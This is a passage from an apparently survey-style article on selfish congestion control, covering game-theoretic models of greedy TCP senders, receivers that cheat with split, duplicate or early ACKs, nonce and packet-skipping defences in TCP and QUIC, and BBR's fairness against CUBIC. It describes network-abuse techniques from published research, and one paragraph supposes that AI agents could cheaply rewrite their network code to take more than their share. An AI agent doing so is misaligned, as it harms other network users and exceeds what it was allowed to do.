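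Nagle himself proposed a market solution. The router keeps a separate queue for each source host and takes one packet from each in turn, a method now known as fair queueing. In the example above, all ten hosts would get 10 megabits per second, and the host that sends 200 would only lengthen its own queue. Under this scheme, a host does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting at the router, because it never misses a turn and its packets wait as little as possible. Nagle acknowledged that a malicious host could still get many turns by forging source addresses. He also thought the method suited entry points to a network better than routers in the middle, where the traffic of many distant hosts mixes.

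Scott Shenker gave this idea a general mathematical form in *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1994). In his model, users choose their sending rates by weighing throughput against delay, and the router's queueing rule decides how much delay each user suffers. At the resulting Nash equilibrium, no user can gain by changing only their own rate. First-come-first-served queues don't guarantee that this equilibrium is fair, unique or easy to reach, but a rule Shenker called Fair Share guarantees all three. If three users send at rates of 1, 2 and 4, the router gives the first unit from each user top priority, then serves the second unit from the two heavier users, and leaves the heaviest user's last two units until the end. Users who send more therefore delay their own extra packets without slowing down lighter users. Shenker also proved that no queueing rule can guarantee the most efficient outcome,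 so selfish users may still end up worse off than they could be, even with Fair Share.

### The TCP game

Most routers of the time did not use such queues, so it was still unclear how much damage selfish TCP senders could do with ordinary ones. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) models this as a game in which each player controls one flow. Each player chooses the additive increase α and the factor β by which the flow multiplies its window after a loss. Standard TCP uses 1 and 1/2. The payoff is goodput, meaning the data a flow transfers minus the data it had to send again. The paper uses analysis and simulation to find the Nash equilibria and checks whether the network still works efficiently at them.

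| Loss recovery | Router queue | Network at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reno | Drop-tail | Reasonably efficient |
| SACK | Drop-tail | Very inefficient |
| SACK | RED | Very inefficient |

A drop-tail queue discards new packets when it is full. Random early detection (RED) starts dropping occasional packets before the queue is full. Selective acknowledgement (SACK) is an addition to TCP that lets the receiver list which packets have arrived.

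Losing several packets at once hurts a Reno sender more than a SACK sender. A greedy sender overshoots a full drop-tail queue by a wide margin and loses many packets from one window. With Reno, it often has to wait for a timeout and restart from one packet, which partly offsets the gain from greed. With SACK, the sender can see all the gaps and repair them together, so this penalty largely disappears. RED does not restore the penalty, because it spreads drops over all flows roughly in proportion to their traffic. SACK helps every honest sender, but it also removed an unintended deterrent to greed.

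Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, set out the payoff for SACK. On a link of capacity *c*, where the other players' increases add up to *A*, a player gets:

- goodput = *c* × α/(*A* + α)

This has the same form as the formula for connection counts. If one of ten players raises its α from 1 to 4, it again gets 31 of 100 megabits per second. A larger α always gets a player more bandwidth, whatever the others do, so at equilibrium α goes to infinity and all players have switched off congestion control. The same happens if α is fixed and players choose β instead, because β goes to 1, which means not slowing down at all.

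Akella and colleagues concluded that the older Internet could have survived greedy users but that the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them. They also found that a simple mechanism based on CHOKe was enough to repair the equilibrium, without full fair queueing. In CHOKe, a router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same flow. A packet from a flow that fills half the queue has a one in two chance of a match, compared with one in twenty for a flow that fills a twentieth. Heavier flows therefore lose a larger share of their packets, and the router doesn't need to keep a record of individual flows.

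### Choosing how many connections to open

The reassuring result for Reno does not hold once users can choose how many connections to open. In a model by Zhang and colleagues, every connection runs standard TCP, and opening another always increases a user's share. If users care only about goodput, the only equilibrium is for everyone to open as many connections as the system allows.

In the ten-user example, everyone then has four connections and is back at 10 megabits per second. Each connection runs at a quarter of its former rate, which requires sixteen times the loss rate under the square-root formula. With 1,500-byte packets and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the loss rate rises from about 0.02 to 0.34 per cent. Zhang and colleagues measure the damage by how much users must send to keep the link full. On a link of capacity *C* with loss rate *p*, this is *C*/(1 − *p*), so with four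 connections per user, the extra traffic is only about 0.3 per cent. But if there is no limit on connections, the loss rate approaches 100 per cent and the waste grows without bound.

The result changes in a second version of the game, which penalises sending. Users subtract β times their sending rate from their goodput, where β is now a weight between 0 and 1 that can stand for the user's own expense or for concern about others. Total traffic at equilibrium is then less than 1/β times the minimum, so with β at 0.7 users never send more than about 1.4 times what is needed. This is only weak reassurance, because in an example with two users on a 10-megabit line, each opens about 661 connections at equilibrium, and the model's formulas imply a loss rate of 22 per cent. As the number of users grows, each opens fewer connections, and beyond a certain number of users everyone opens only one.

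In this version, selfishness also removes standard TCP's bias against users with long round-trip times. These users open proportionally more connections, so a user with twice the round-trip time opens twice as many, and all users get equal shares of the link. A further version counts the computing power that open connections use against each user, and the user with the more powerful machine then gets more of the link.

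### If nobody backs off

*A mathematical model for the TCP Tragedy of the Commons* (López, del Rey Almansa and colleagues, 2005) defines selfish sending as a tragedy if each host always has an incentive to turn selfish and each is worse off when all are selfish than when all cooperate.

In the simplest form of their model, time runs in slots and the line carries one packet per slot. With ten hosts, an honest host sends only in its own slot out of every ten. A selfish host can try in every slot, and the router picks at random when packets compete. For ten hosts, their formulas give these shares of the line:

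| Selfish hosts | Each selfish host | Each honest host |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 55% | 5% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

Hosts have an incentive to defect at every stage. The first defector raises its share of the line from 10 to 55 per cent, and the last honest host can raise its share from 1 to 10 per cent by joining the rest. Yet when all ten are selfish, each has the same share it started with, so the second condition fails. This version of the model has only one router and assumes that every packet that gets through is useful. A real tragedy requires some of the line's capacity to be wasted. López and colleagues therefore add duplicate packets to the model, the same kind of waste that drove the collapse of 1986.

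In 2009, Thomas Bonald, Mathieu Feuillet and Alexandre Proutière extended the question to whole networks in *Is the "Law of the Jungle" Sustainable for the Internet?* They assumed that all senders always transmit at their maximum rate. Instead of resending lost packets, senders use an ideal code that lets the receiver rebuild the data from whatever arrives, so there are no duplicates. Packets can still waste capacity on one link before a later link drops them, as Floyd described. Even so, most of the network layouts they studied could carry more than 90 per cent of the load that a perfectly controlled network could, provided that each sender's maximum rate was at least ten to a hundred times smaller than the capacity of the links. A simple rule for dropping packets fairly between flows raised this to 100 per cent.

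So a network can avoid collapse without congestion control, but this depends on the code and on slow access lines. A home user with a modest connection meets the second condition, but a machine in a data centre doesn't if its own connection is as fast as the links it crosses. The 90 per cent figure is also for the network as a whole, so an honest sender can still end up with 1 per cent of a line.

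### Choosing between CUBIC and BBR

In practice, website operators have a narrower choice, among a few ready-made algorithms. Companies that switched to BBR, such as Dropbox and Spotify, most often cited better throughput. Mishra, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Conjecture* that such choices would lead to a stable mixture of CUBIC and BBR, determined mainly by router buffer size. In *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) then developed a model and tested it.

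In the model, BBR limits the data it keeps in flight to twice its estimate of what the path holds without a queue, while CUBIC has no such cap and fills the buffer until it overflows. As a result, the BBR flows' combined share of the link grows little or not at all when more flows use BBR. Suppose ten flows share a link, and the buffer can hold five times as much data as the path itself. If all the CUBIC flows back off together, the BBR flows get about 40 per cent of the link between them. With two BBR flows, each would get 20 per cent, which is twice an equal share, so a CUBIC site would gain by switching to BBR. With eight, each would get only 5 per cent, and BBR sites would do better to switch back. The equilibrium is at four BBR flows and six CUBIC flows, where each BBR flow gets an equal share of 10 per cent. If the CUBIC flows instead back off one at a time, the BBR flows get somewhat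 more in total and the equilibrium moves to about six BBR flows.

Mishra and colleagues checked this with 50 flows on real equipment, trying every split between the two algorithms at two link speeds and three round-trip times. They looked for equilibria, splits in which no single flow could gain by switching algorithms. The equilibria they found lay within the predicted range, except with very large buffers, where BBR no longer reaches its cap. Larger buffers favoured CUBIC. They also found equilibria when they mixed flows with round-trip times of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds, and in these the CUBIC flows were always those with the shortest round-trip times.

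The experiments support the model well for long, throughput-oriented transfers that share one bottleneck. It is less clear whether the Internet meets those conditions. Mishra (2021), in slides for *Conjecture*, listed as caveats that the Internet does not follow economic game theory and that paths with several bottlenecks, large numbers of flows and active queue management might change the result. Taht (2022) brought up the later paper in a mailing-list thread titled *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, and Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, objected that it covers only steady bulk transfers, whereas on real links short flows constantly come and go and cause losses. He wrote that on a path with a 30-millisecond round trip and a fair share of 25 megabits per second, CUBIC cannot use its share if such losses come more often than about every two seconds. BBR was designed to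 withstand these losses, so a site could have good reason to choose it even where it has no advantage in bulk transfers.

Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023) challenged the prediction of a mixture with an experimental study, *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*. The 2022 model also allows BBR to take over completely, if its flows get more than an equal share in every mixture. That model describes the first version of BBR, which largely ignored loss, so its equilibrium shares may not carry over to the third version, although tests with the second version showed a similar pattern.

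### Where the prisoner's dilemma fits

Accounts of selfish congestion control often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In lecture notes for a networking course at Purdue University, Park gives two senders payoffs of 5 each if they both cooperate and 3 each if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 9 and the other gets 1.

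The comparison is right about the incentive. In the TCP game with SACK, the connection game and the slot model, each player gains by defecting, whatever the others do. Staying honest therefore doesn't protect a sender, and a sender that knows the others are honest gains the most by defecting.

The model is less reliable about where defection leads. The drop in payoff from 5 to 3 is an assumption, and its real size depends on the network. If all ten users open four connections each, every user still gets 10 megabits per second and wastes a fraction of a per cent. If they all resend data that has already arrived, they may get almost nothing. Changing the queue can also remove the dilemma. Under Nagle's round-robin queue, for example, a host gains nothing by sending more.

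The choice between CUBIC and BBR is a different kind of game in Mishra and colleagues' model. Using BBR benefits a sender when few others use it but not when many do, so selfish choices lead to a mixture rather than universal defection. Senders may still be worse off collectively. In one of their tests with ten flows, the queueing delay hardly changed with the mixture unless all ten ran BBR, so a site that wanted shorter delays could gain little by switching alone.

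A two-player model is also misleading because each player can see what the other did and respond. A sender on a busy link shares it with unknown senders and can detect only lost packets. Nagle mentioned the prisoner's dilemma but thought the tragedy of the commons was a closer match. In a commons, each person gains by using more of a free resource, and the resource gets worse as the number of users grows.

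### Repeated play, limited demand and the cost of switching

By 2004 the prediction for SACK had failed. Christin and colleagues noted that SACK and NewReno, a variant with a similar equilibrium, together carried the overwhelming majority of Internet traffic. If users had behaved as the game predicts, they would have switched off congestion control, but the Internet showed no sign of a collapse caused by misbehaving senders. The models omit several factors that might explain this.

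One reason selfish senders might still cooperate is that they meet more than once. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) explains TCP's congestion control as a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game, in which cooperation can be in each player's own interest. Suppose two senders with Park's payoffs cooperate until one defects and then never cooperate again. Cooperation brings 5 in every round, while a defector gets 9 once and 3 from then on. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 5/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. This may describe two large companies whose traffic meets on the same links every day. It fits ordinary flows poorly, because many last only a few round trips, and a sender that loses a packet can't tell who caused the loss or retaliate against them specifically.

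The models also assume that every sender always has more data to send, but many do not. A video stream that needs 5 megabits per second gains nothing from four connections if it already gets 10. If all ten users in the example were watching such streams, half the link would be idle and there would be no dilemma. But demand depends on what people want to do, and it can change when programs start fetching data on their behalf.

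The explanation that Christin and colleagues offer is the cost of switching. Akella's team had already suggested that users may find it technically difficult to make their machines greedy. Christin and colleagues put this into the model by assuming that players stay with what they have unless a change would gain them more than some amount ε. If everyone starts with an increase of 1 and nobody can raise it by more than *K*, standard TCP is stable as soon as:

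- ε ≥ *c* × *K*/*n*

With a thousand senders on a 100-megabit link and *K* at 3, a defector can gain at most 0.3 megabits per second. Few people would rewrite their operating system for that, but this argument relies on the absolute size of the gain. An equal share of the link is 0.1 megabits per second, so the defector would get almost four times what it had, and its download would finish in about a quarter of the time. A company that already had half the link would go from 50 to 80 per cent by the same change, a much smaller gain in proportion but a hundred times larger in megabits per second.

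Christin and colleagues raise the objection that perfect rationality is a more reasonable assumption for automated agents than for people. They reply that TCP senders are automated and still do not behave as a Nash equilibrium predicts. But those senders ran code that people had written and few users knew how to change. If that difficulty kept them compliant, the explanation does not apply to AI agents that can easily rewrite their own network code. For such an agent, ε could be close to zero, and the model would then return to its original prediction.

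## Controlled tests of receivers that cheat

In the game-theoretic models, each player controls the sending rate of its own flow. A browser, or an AI agent that fetches web pages, mostly receives data. The server keeps the congestion window, so the client can't change it directly. But the client sends the acknowledgements (ACKs) that the server relies on. It can misreport what has arrived and so cause a server that follows the protocol to send too fast.

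### Three ways to misreport

*TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell et al., 1999) describes three ways a receiver can cheat. Each exploits a rule that works well when receivers are honest.

One way a receiver can cheat is to split acknowledgements. TCP numbers its data by the byte, but a classic sender in slow start adds a packet to its window for every ACK, however few bytes that ACK covers. If the receiver answers every packet with four ACKs, each for a quarter of the data, the window grows fivefold every round trip, from 1 packet to 5, 25 and 125, instead of doubling.

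A receiver can also cheat by inventing duplicate ACKs. After a loss, the sender treats each further duplicate as evidence that one more packet has left the network, and allows itself to send a new packet in its place. A duplicate doesn't identify the packet that triggered it, so the receiver can fabricate any number of them.

The receiver can also acknowledge data before it arrives, so the sender measures too short a round trip. If the ACKs come back in half the true time, the window grows twice as fast. Early ACKs also cover packets that a router has dropped, so the sender gets no sign of congestion and never resends the lost packets. This leaves gaps in the data, but some receivers can tolerate them. *A TCP Test to Allow Senders to Identify Receiver Cheating* (Moncaster, Briscoe and Jacquet, 2007) points out that streamed audio and video can play with some data missing, and that a web client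 can fetch the missing parts of a file over a second connection.

Savage and colleagues implemented all three methods in Linux with fewer than 75 lines of code. When their modified client downloaded a web page, split ACKs or invented duplicates made the server send all but the first few packets in a single burst. With early ACKs, the client received the data sooner than an unmodified client would have. They also examined popular operating systems, including Windows, Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD. Most were vulnerable to all three methods, and all accepted early ACKs. Careful programming could not prevent this, because the fault lay in the rules that the TCP standard set for senders. They argued that web users had both the motive and the opportunity to exploit the flaw.

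Senders can counter two of the methods on their own. The 2009 standard by Allman and colleagues recommends counting the bytes each ACK covers, which makes splitting pointless. It also allows senders to limit how many extra packets they release in response to duplicates. Neither measure helps against early ACKs, because a sender can't tell them from ACKs sent on time.

### A number that only a real recipient knows

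To catch early ACKs, the sender has to require information that the receiver can have only if the data arrived. Savage and colleagues proposed a nonce, a random number that the sender puts in each packet and the receiver has to return. In their cumulative version, the receiver returns the sum of all the numbers so far. Suppose four packets carry the numbers 7, 3, 9 and 4. An ACK for all four must include the total, 23. A receiver that never got the second packet has a sum of only 20 and lacks the number it needs to reach the total.

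The running total is needed because a receiver could otherwise hide a lost packet. One ACK often covers several packets, and ACKs sometimes get lost. If the receiver had to return only the number from the latest packet, it could send no ACK for a lost packet and acknowledge the next one correctly. The sender would assume that an ACK had been lost.

A guess at a 32-bit number would succeed about once in four billion tries. The receiver can still withhold or delay its ACKs, but that slows its own download. Savage and colleagues therefore concluded that misbehaving could only lower a receiver's rate, which makes this a market solution in Nagle's terms.

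However, TCP has no field for such a number, so the software at both ends has to change. *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* (Sherwood, Bhattacharjee and Braud, 2005) describes the problem this would create for servers. A server that requires nonces loses every client that has not been updated, but if it exempts those clients, a cheating receiver can avoid the check by pretending to be one of them.

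### The ECN nonce and its retirement

An IETF document did include a much smaller nonce, as part of Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN). Under ECN, a router whose queue is filling up marks packets instead of dropping them. The receiver reports the mark in its ACKs, and the sender slows down as it would after a loss. ECN makes lying more attractive, because the receiver of a marked packet already has all of its data and only needs to leave out the report.

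The ECN field in a packet's header has two values that both mean "no congestion so far". *Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces* (Spring, Wetherall and Ely, 2003) proposed that the sender choose between them at random, so that the choice serves as a one-bit nonce. A router that marks the packet overwrites this bit. The receiver returns the running sum of the nonces as a single bit, 0 for even and 1 for odd. If the sum starts at 1 and the packets carry 0, 1, 1 and 1, the correct replies are 1, 0, 1 and 0. If a router marks the second packet, a receiver hiding the mark has to guess the sum, with a 1 in 2 chance of being wrong. The chance of hiding ten marks in a row is 1 in 1,024. The receiver also lacks the bit from any packet that hasn't reached it, so the same check catches hidden losses and early ACKs.

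Every part of the scheme was optional. Receivers didn't have to return the sum, senders didn't have to check it, and each sender could decide how to respond if it was wrong. To encourage receivers to take part, Spring and colleagues allowed senders to slow down connections to those that didn't, or to stop using ECN with them. Moncaster and colleagues replied in 2007 that there were no implementations of the nonce, so senders that did this would penalize nearly every receiver.

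Little had changed by 2014, when a survey covered the million most popular web servers. Black (2018), in *Relaxing Restrictions on Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Experimentation*, reports that 581,711 of them negotiated ECN over IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol, and that none of these used both values. Over the newer IPv6, four out of 17,028 did, which faulty equipment along the path could explain. The IETF formally ended the experiment in November 2017 with a mailing-list notice, *Moved to Historic* (2017). Black then freed the second value for new experiments with congestion marking. He acknowledged that the nonce worked as specified. It failed because both ends had to adopt it, and a receiver that might cheat had no reason to do so.

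### Early acknowledgement as an attack

A selfish receiver still needs the complete download, which limits how much data it can falsely acknowledge. Sherwood and colleagues studied a receiver meant only to flood the network. Gaps in the data don't matter to such a receiver, so it can acknowledge everything early and keep many servers sending at full speed at once.

A single 54-byte ACK, including headers, can confirm a whole window of data. With the usual maximum window of 65,535 bytes, the server responds with about 72,000 bytes, including headers, which is 1,336 times the size of the ACK. In theory, an attacker with a 56-kilobit modem could make a set of servers send a combined total of more than 9 million bytes per second. With the most extreme connection settings, the calculated ratio was above 32 million.

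Sherwood and colleagues measured much lower factors on real machines. A Linux server sent 252 times as much traffic as the attacker, Solaris 202 times, Mac OS X 52 times and Windows XP 41 times. To test the effect on other users, they had an honest client download 100 megabytes from a web server on a 10-megabit line while a single attacker was active.

| Attacker | Honest client's download time |
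|---|---|
| None | 89 seconds |
| On a home line elsewhere, fetching a 100-megabyte file | 780 seconds |
| On the server's local network, fetching a 100-megabyte file | 1,552 seconds |
| On the local network, fetching a 10-megabyte file | 281 seconds |
| On the local network, fetching a 512-kilobyte file | 107 seconds |

The home line could send no more than 128 kilobits per second, yet the attack made the honest download almost nine times slower. These tests are good evidence that one weak attacker can spoil a server's connection for others. The "Internet-wide" collapse in the title is based on calculations and on simulations with hundreds of servers. Sherwood and colleagues considered a real test on that scale irresponsible and possibly illegal. Even their small test led network operators to temporarily block traffic to one researcher's home. Some of the largest theoretical figures assume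 that every server can send over 220 megabytes per second, and Sherwood and colleagues could not estimate how many attackers a collapse would take. According to Moncaster and colleagues, the United States Computer Emergency Readiness Team issued a warning to 80 equipment makers and vendors in 2005.

### Tests that a receiver cannot decline

Sherwood and colleagues also proposed a defence that only the server has to install. The server occasionally skips a packet on purpose and sends the ones after it. TCP requires a receiver to repeat its last ACK until the gap is filled, so a receiver that acknowledges data beyond the gap must be cheating. Because packets also get lost by accident, a cheating receiver cannot tell which gaps are tests. The Linux code was fewer than 200 lines long, and someone who had never worked on the Linux kernel wrote and tested it in under a week. With one test every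 100 to 200 ACKs, the 100-megabyte download took less than 0.1 per cent longer.

Moncaster and colleagues found two faults with the skipped-packet test. The omitted data arrives a round trip late, which may bother applications that need quick responses. And without selective acknowledgements (SACK), the sender cannot tell the gap it created from a genuine loss just after it. They therefore put a milder test first, in which the sender delays a packet by a few places. If the sender transmits it after the four packets that should have followed it, an honest receiver sends four duplicate ACKs before it arrives. If the receiver sends none, the sender suspects it of cheating and runs a version of the skipped-packet test, which gives proof.

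A cheating receiver could try to pass the test by waiting at every gap to see whether the packet arrives. But the wait lengthens the round-trip time that the sender measures, which slows the download about as much as honest behavior would. The test therefore removes the gain from lying, as the nonce does, and a receiver cannot avoid it by claiming to run old software.

Moncaster and colleagues advised closing the connection when a receiver is caught cheating, but they warned against blocking its address afterwards, since many customers of an Internet provider may share a small pool of addresses. An outsider who guessed a connection's sequence numbers could also forge ACKs to make an honest receiver appear to cheat. Moncaster and colleagues thought operators of large servers had a selfish reason to run the test, because capacity taken by cheating receivers is unavailable to others. TCP's standards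 never required either test.

### Eleven of sixteen QUIC servers

QUIC's designers knew about early ACKs, and the skip test adds almost no overhead in their protocol. TCP numbers bytes, so a sender that skips a number leaves out part of the file and has to send it later. QUIC numbers packets, never reuses a number, and resends lost data under a new one, so a server can skip packet number 9 without leaving out any data. An honest client will never acknowledge packet 9, but a client that acknowledges packets before they arrive probably will.

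Even so, the working group didn't agree to make skipping packet numbers compulsory. In the IETF mailing list thread *Are random packet number skips still relevant for opportunistic ACK protection?* (2018), one participant withdrew an earlier comment after separating two forms of the attack. One redirects traffic at a third party, which QUIC can prevent by verifying the path, and the other exhausts the server itself. Under the final standard, an endpoint "MAY" skip packet numbers, which in IETF documents means that skipping is optional, rather than recommended ("SHOULD") or required ("MUST").

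Navarre and Bonaventure (2025), in *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, tested whether servers use the option to skip packet numbers. They downloaded a 30-megabyte file from each of the 16 servers in a public test suite and looked for gaps in the packet numbers. Eleven servers, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mozilla, left no gaps. Three of the eleven, including Cloudflare's quiche, did not even check whether they had sent the packets that a client acknowledged.

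They then wrote a client that acknowledged data increasingly far ahead of what it had received, and put it behind a 5-megabit-per-second link. All eleven servers sent faster than the link could carry. Microsoft's server reached 1.5 gigabits per second, 300 times the link's capacity. It kept sending for about two seconds, then closed the connection when the client acknowledged a packet it had not yet sent. The servers from Alibaba and Meta sent between 100 and 300 megabits per second, Alibaba's for 50 seconds and Meta's for five.

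The choice of congestion control mattered, but its effect varied by server. BBR sometimes slows down to probe the path without having seen a loss. On ngtcp2, another of the eleven servers, the client didn't account for this, so it acknowledged packets the server hadn't yet sent and lost its connection. On quiche, which accepted any ACK, BBR sent more than twice as fast as CUBIC, because early ACKs shorten the round-trip times that BBR relies on. Navarre and Bonaventure expected that a better client could also predict BBR's slowdowns, but they didn't test this.

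The researchers repeated the attack on the live servers of a large content delivery network, a company that serves websites from many locations, with its consent. They hosted a site with eight images, 17 megabytes in all, and limited their own link to 1 megabit per second. An honest client never drew more than 1.1 megabits per second, while the cheating client drew up to 100, measured at the point just before the limit. The path could carry 700 without the limit, but the researchers didn't try to reach that rate because they wanted to avoid harming the network.

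In both experiments, the client's link stayed as slow as before, and most of the extra packets never got through it. The results show that a client can make these servers flood a network, but not that a selfish user would get files faster. That would depend on whether the bottleneck had spare capacity or other flows to displace.

Two other findings matter more for selfish use. The client's outgoing traffic looked normal and was even lighter than an honest client's, because an honest client's ACKs have to list all the gaps. QUIC also encrypts ACKs, so equipment along the path cannot inspect them. Cheating has also become easier to install. Savage and colleagues had to alter an operating system, whereas Navarre and Bonaventure built their client as an ordinary application on top of quiche, which is open source. Switching, as Christin and colleagues described it, therefore takes much less effort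 for a QUIC client.

### Patches after the warning

Navarre and Bonaventure warned the developers before publishing and wrote a patch for quiche that added 187 lines. The patch skipped at most one packet number in 131,072. In their test, the patched server reached 18 megabits per second and took 17 seconds to detect the cheating client. Skipping numbers more often would expose cheating sooner but make honest clients' ACKs longer.

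Cloudflare tied the gaps to the congestion window, so that faster connections don't go unchecked for longer. With a window of 100 packets, the next gap comes after 70 to 220 packets. According to Cloudflare's *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025), the company heard of the problem on 10 April 2025, finished patching its servers on 16 May and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Go's *quic* library now uses the same defence but spaces the gaps further apart as a connection gets older.

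Navarre and Bonaventure told the QUIC working group that five of the eleven vulnerable servers had patches by July 2025, which brought the number of protected servers to ten out of sixteen. Meta and nginx were still working on theirs, and Microsoft had not answered. Mozilla and the developers of two smaller projects knew about the problem but did not plan to fix it for the time being. Most of the sixteen servers had still been vulnerable after four years of an optional rule, but a direct warning got almost half of the vulnerable ones fixed within months.

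### Linux TCP in 2025

At the same IETF meeting, Baerts, Navarre and Bonaventure reported in *Opportunistic ACKs in TCP* that early ACKs still work against Linux, 26 years after Savage and colleagues described them. They tested a client on a 10-megabit link and a server with a 1-gigabit connection, and found that a cautious client can escape detection altogether. The signs of cheating are a large window, no resent packets, few ACKs for the amount of data and a steady round-trip time. But an honest client on a good connection can look much the same, and a cheating client can fake most of the signs.

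A cheating receiver that makes a mistake can also recover more easily in TCP than in QUIC. When an ACK arrives for data that the sender has not sent yet, TCP's rules require the sender to ignore it and reply with its true position, which helps the cheat resynchronize. Most QUIC servers close the connection instead. That would be risky in TCP because, as Sherwood and colleagues had warned, outsiders could then cut off honest users by forging a single ACK.

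Baerts and colleagues suggested a remedy close to the one from 2005. The server would hold back a packet only occasionally, and only in long downloads with large windows, to limit delay and memory use. Capping the rate of each connection is simpler, and Linux already allows it. Sherwood and colleagues had objected to caps because they slow down honest clients with fast links, and because an attacker can compensate by using more servers. The second objection doesn't apply to a selfish client that downloads from one server.

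Baerts and colleagues then asked why nobody had fixed this problem for so long, and whether anybody should. Perhaps it does no serious harm, or nobody has exploited it. Attackers may find it easier to obtain a large network of hijacked computers. Rate caps may be enough. The abuse may also go unnoticed because operators pay little attention to the traffic that leaves their servers.

Laboratory tests cannot decide between these explanations, because they show that a server will accept a false ACK but not how many clients send one. Navarre and Bonaventure acknowledged that they had no figures on the attack outside their own experiments. Cloudflare's finding covers only one company's servers, and since a cheating client's traffic looks normal from outside, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that clients are honest. Server operators may be able to collect better evidence. A server that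 skips packet numbers tests every client whose download is long enough, so its operator could count how many clients acknowledge a skipped number. Five of the sixteen servers were already skipping numbers before the study, but Navarre and Bonaventure could only suggest that content providers might know more about how common the attack is.

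## Controlled tests of senders that do not yield

A sender sets its own congestion window, so it can take more than its share without the false acknowledgements that a receiver would need. It may do so because its algorithm has a side effect that its designers didn't foresee, because its user configured it to ignore congestion, or because its designers trained it to serve one user without regard to others. Researchers have tested all three cases in laboratories, mostly with a few long transfers on a single link.

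### One BBR flow against sixteen

BBR is the best-studied case of an unintended effect. For *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (2019), Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues ran one flow using the first version of BBR against CUBIC flows on a 10-megabit link. The round trip took 40 milliseconds without a queue, and the buffer could hold 32 times as much data as the path itself. Against sixteen CUBIC flows, the BBR flow took about 40 per cent of the link, almost seven times an equal share, while each CUBIC flow got less than 4 per cent. Their slides compare this result with an early Google test with the same link speed and buffer size, in which a single BBR flow took 40 per cent and a single CUBIC flow took 60. BBR got less than an equal share in the Google test because it had only one competitor, and its share was about the same when it had sixteen.

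The cause is BBR's limit on data in flight, which its designers added as a safety measure to cope with delayed ACKs. The limit is twice BBR's estimate of how much data the path can hold without a queue. BBR periodically probes for more bandwidth by sending 25 per cent faster. On a busy link this overfills the buffer, all flows lose packets, and the CUBIC flows back off. The first version of BBR ignores the losses, measures that more of its data got through than before, and raises its rate. This repeats until its data in flight reaches the limit.

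The limit itself depends on the CUBIC flows. To measure the empty path, BBR almost stops sending for at least 200 milliseconds every ten seconds, so that its own packets leave the queue. The CUBIC packets stay there, and BBR counts the delay they cause as part of the path's length. Let *c* be the link's capacity, *q* the size of the buffer and *p* the combined share of the CUBIC flows. If the buffer is full and much larger than the path, then:

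- BBR's bandwidth estimate = (1 − *p*)*c*
- BBR's round-trip estimate = *pq*/*c*
- BBR's limit = 2 × (1 − *p*)*c* × *pq*/*c* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*
- BBR's data in flight = (1 − *p*)*q*

BBR stops growing when the last two quantities are equal, which happens at *p* = 1/2. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of CUBIC flows, so BBR gets half the link whether it has one competitor or sixteen. Its average share is lower than half because it sends almost nothing while it measures the path. If the limit is four times the estimate instead of twice, the calculation predicts a share of 75 per cent, and a BBR flow that Ware and colleagues modified this way did settle there. Their full model, which adds the path's own delay and several BBR flows, predicted BBR's throughput against CUBIC with a median error of 5 per cent.

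### Disagreement over BBRv3

Google has since revised BBR twice, and BBRv3 slows down after losses. Cardwell and colleagues list approximately fair sharing as one of its aims. BBRv3 is also designed to keep its in-flight data 15 per cent below the volume it estimates to be safe, leaving room for other traffic.

Test results differ on how fairly BBRv3 shares a link. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Potential of BBRv3*, found it almost as unfair to CUBIC as BBRv1, especially with small buffers. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, found that with small buffers it took close to its fair share, less than BBRv1 took and more than BBRv2. With buffers 16 to 64 times the path's bandwidth-delay product, BBRv3 took less than its fair share against CUBIC and did better against Reno, which is less aggressive.

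Sarpkaya and colleagues think the difference comes from round-trip times, which were 100 milliseconds in the earlier study and 30 or 40 in theirs. Small buffers cause frequent losses, and CUBIC recovers from each loss more slowly when the round trip is longer, which gives BBRv3 time to take the capacity. But this can't be the whole explanation. Scherrer and colleagues also used a round trip of 40 milliseconds, with a buffer one and a half times the size of the path, and found that BBRv3 took too much. They ran ten flows on a 100-megabit link, whereas the more favorable result came from tests with a single CUBIC or Reno flow on slower links. When Sarpkaya and colleagues ran five flows of each kind at 100 megabits, BBRv3 was slightly less fair than BBRv2 but still fairer than BBRv1.

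The control-theoretic analysis by Scherrer and colleagues also explains why the first version of BBR and CUBIC often never settle. If CUBIC's window is large when BBR measures the path, the queue doesn't empty and BBR overestimates the round-trip time, by about 34 per cent at one point in their test. The overestimate raises BBR's limit for the next ten seconds, which lets BBR push CUBIC's window down. At the next measurement, CUBIC's window is small, so the queue empties and BBR measures the round-trip time correctly. BBR's limit then falls and CUBIC's window grows back, until BBR eventually overestimates again. The analysis predicts more of this oscillation on faster links, longer paths and larger buffers. The second and third versions of BBR stop the oscillation because their tighter limits make the sending rate depend less on the estimate. In most of the tests, however, the second version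 got less than its share.

Google did not aim for any of the bandwidth shares measured in these tests, and it changed the algorithm in response to criticism. BBRv3 still shares bandwidth well in some conditions and badly in others. A developer who tested it only against one CUBIC flow on a short path could honestly report that it was fair.

### Identical senders can starve each other

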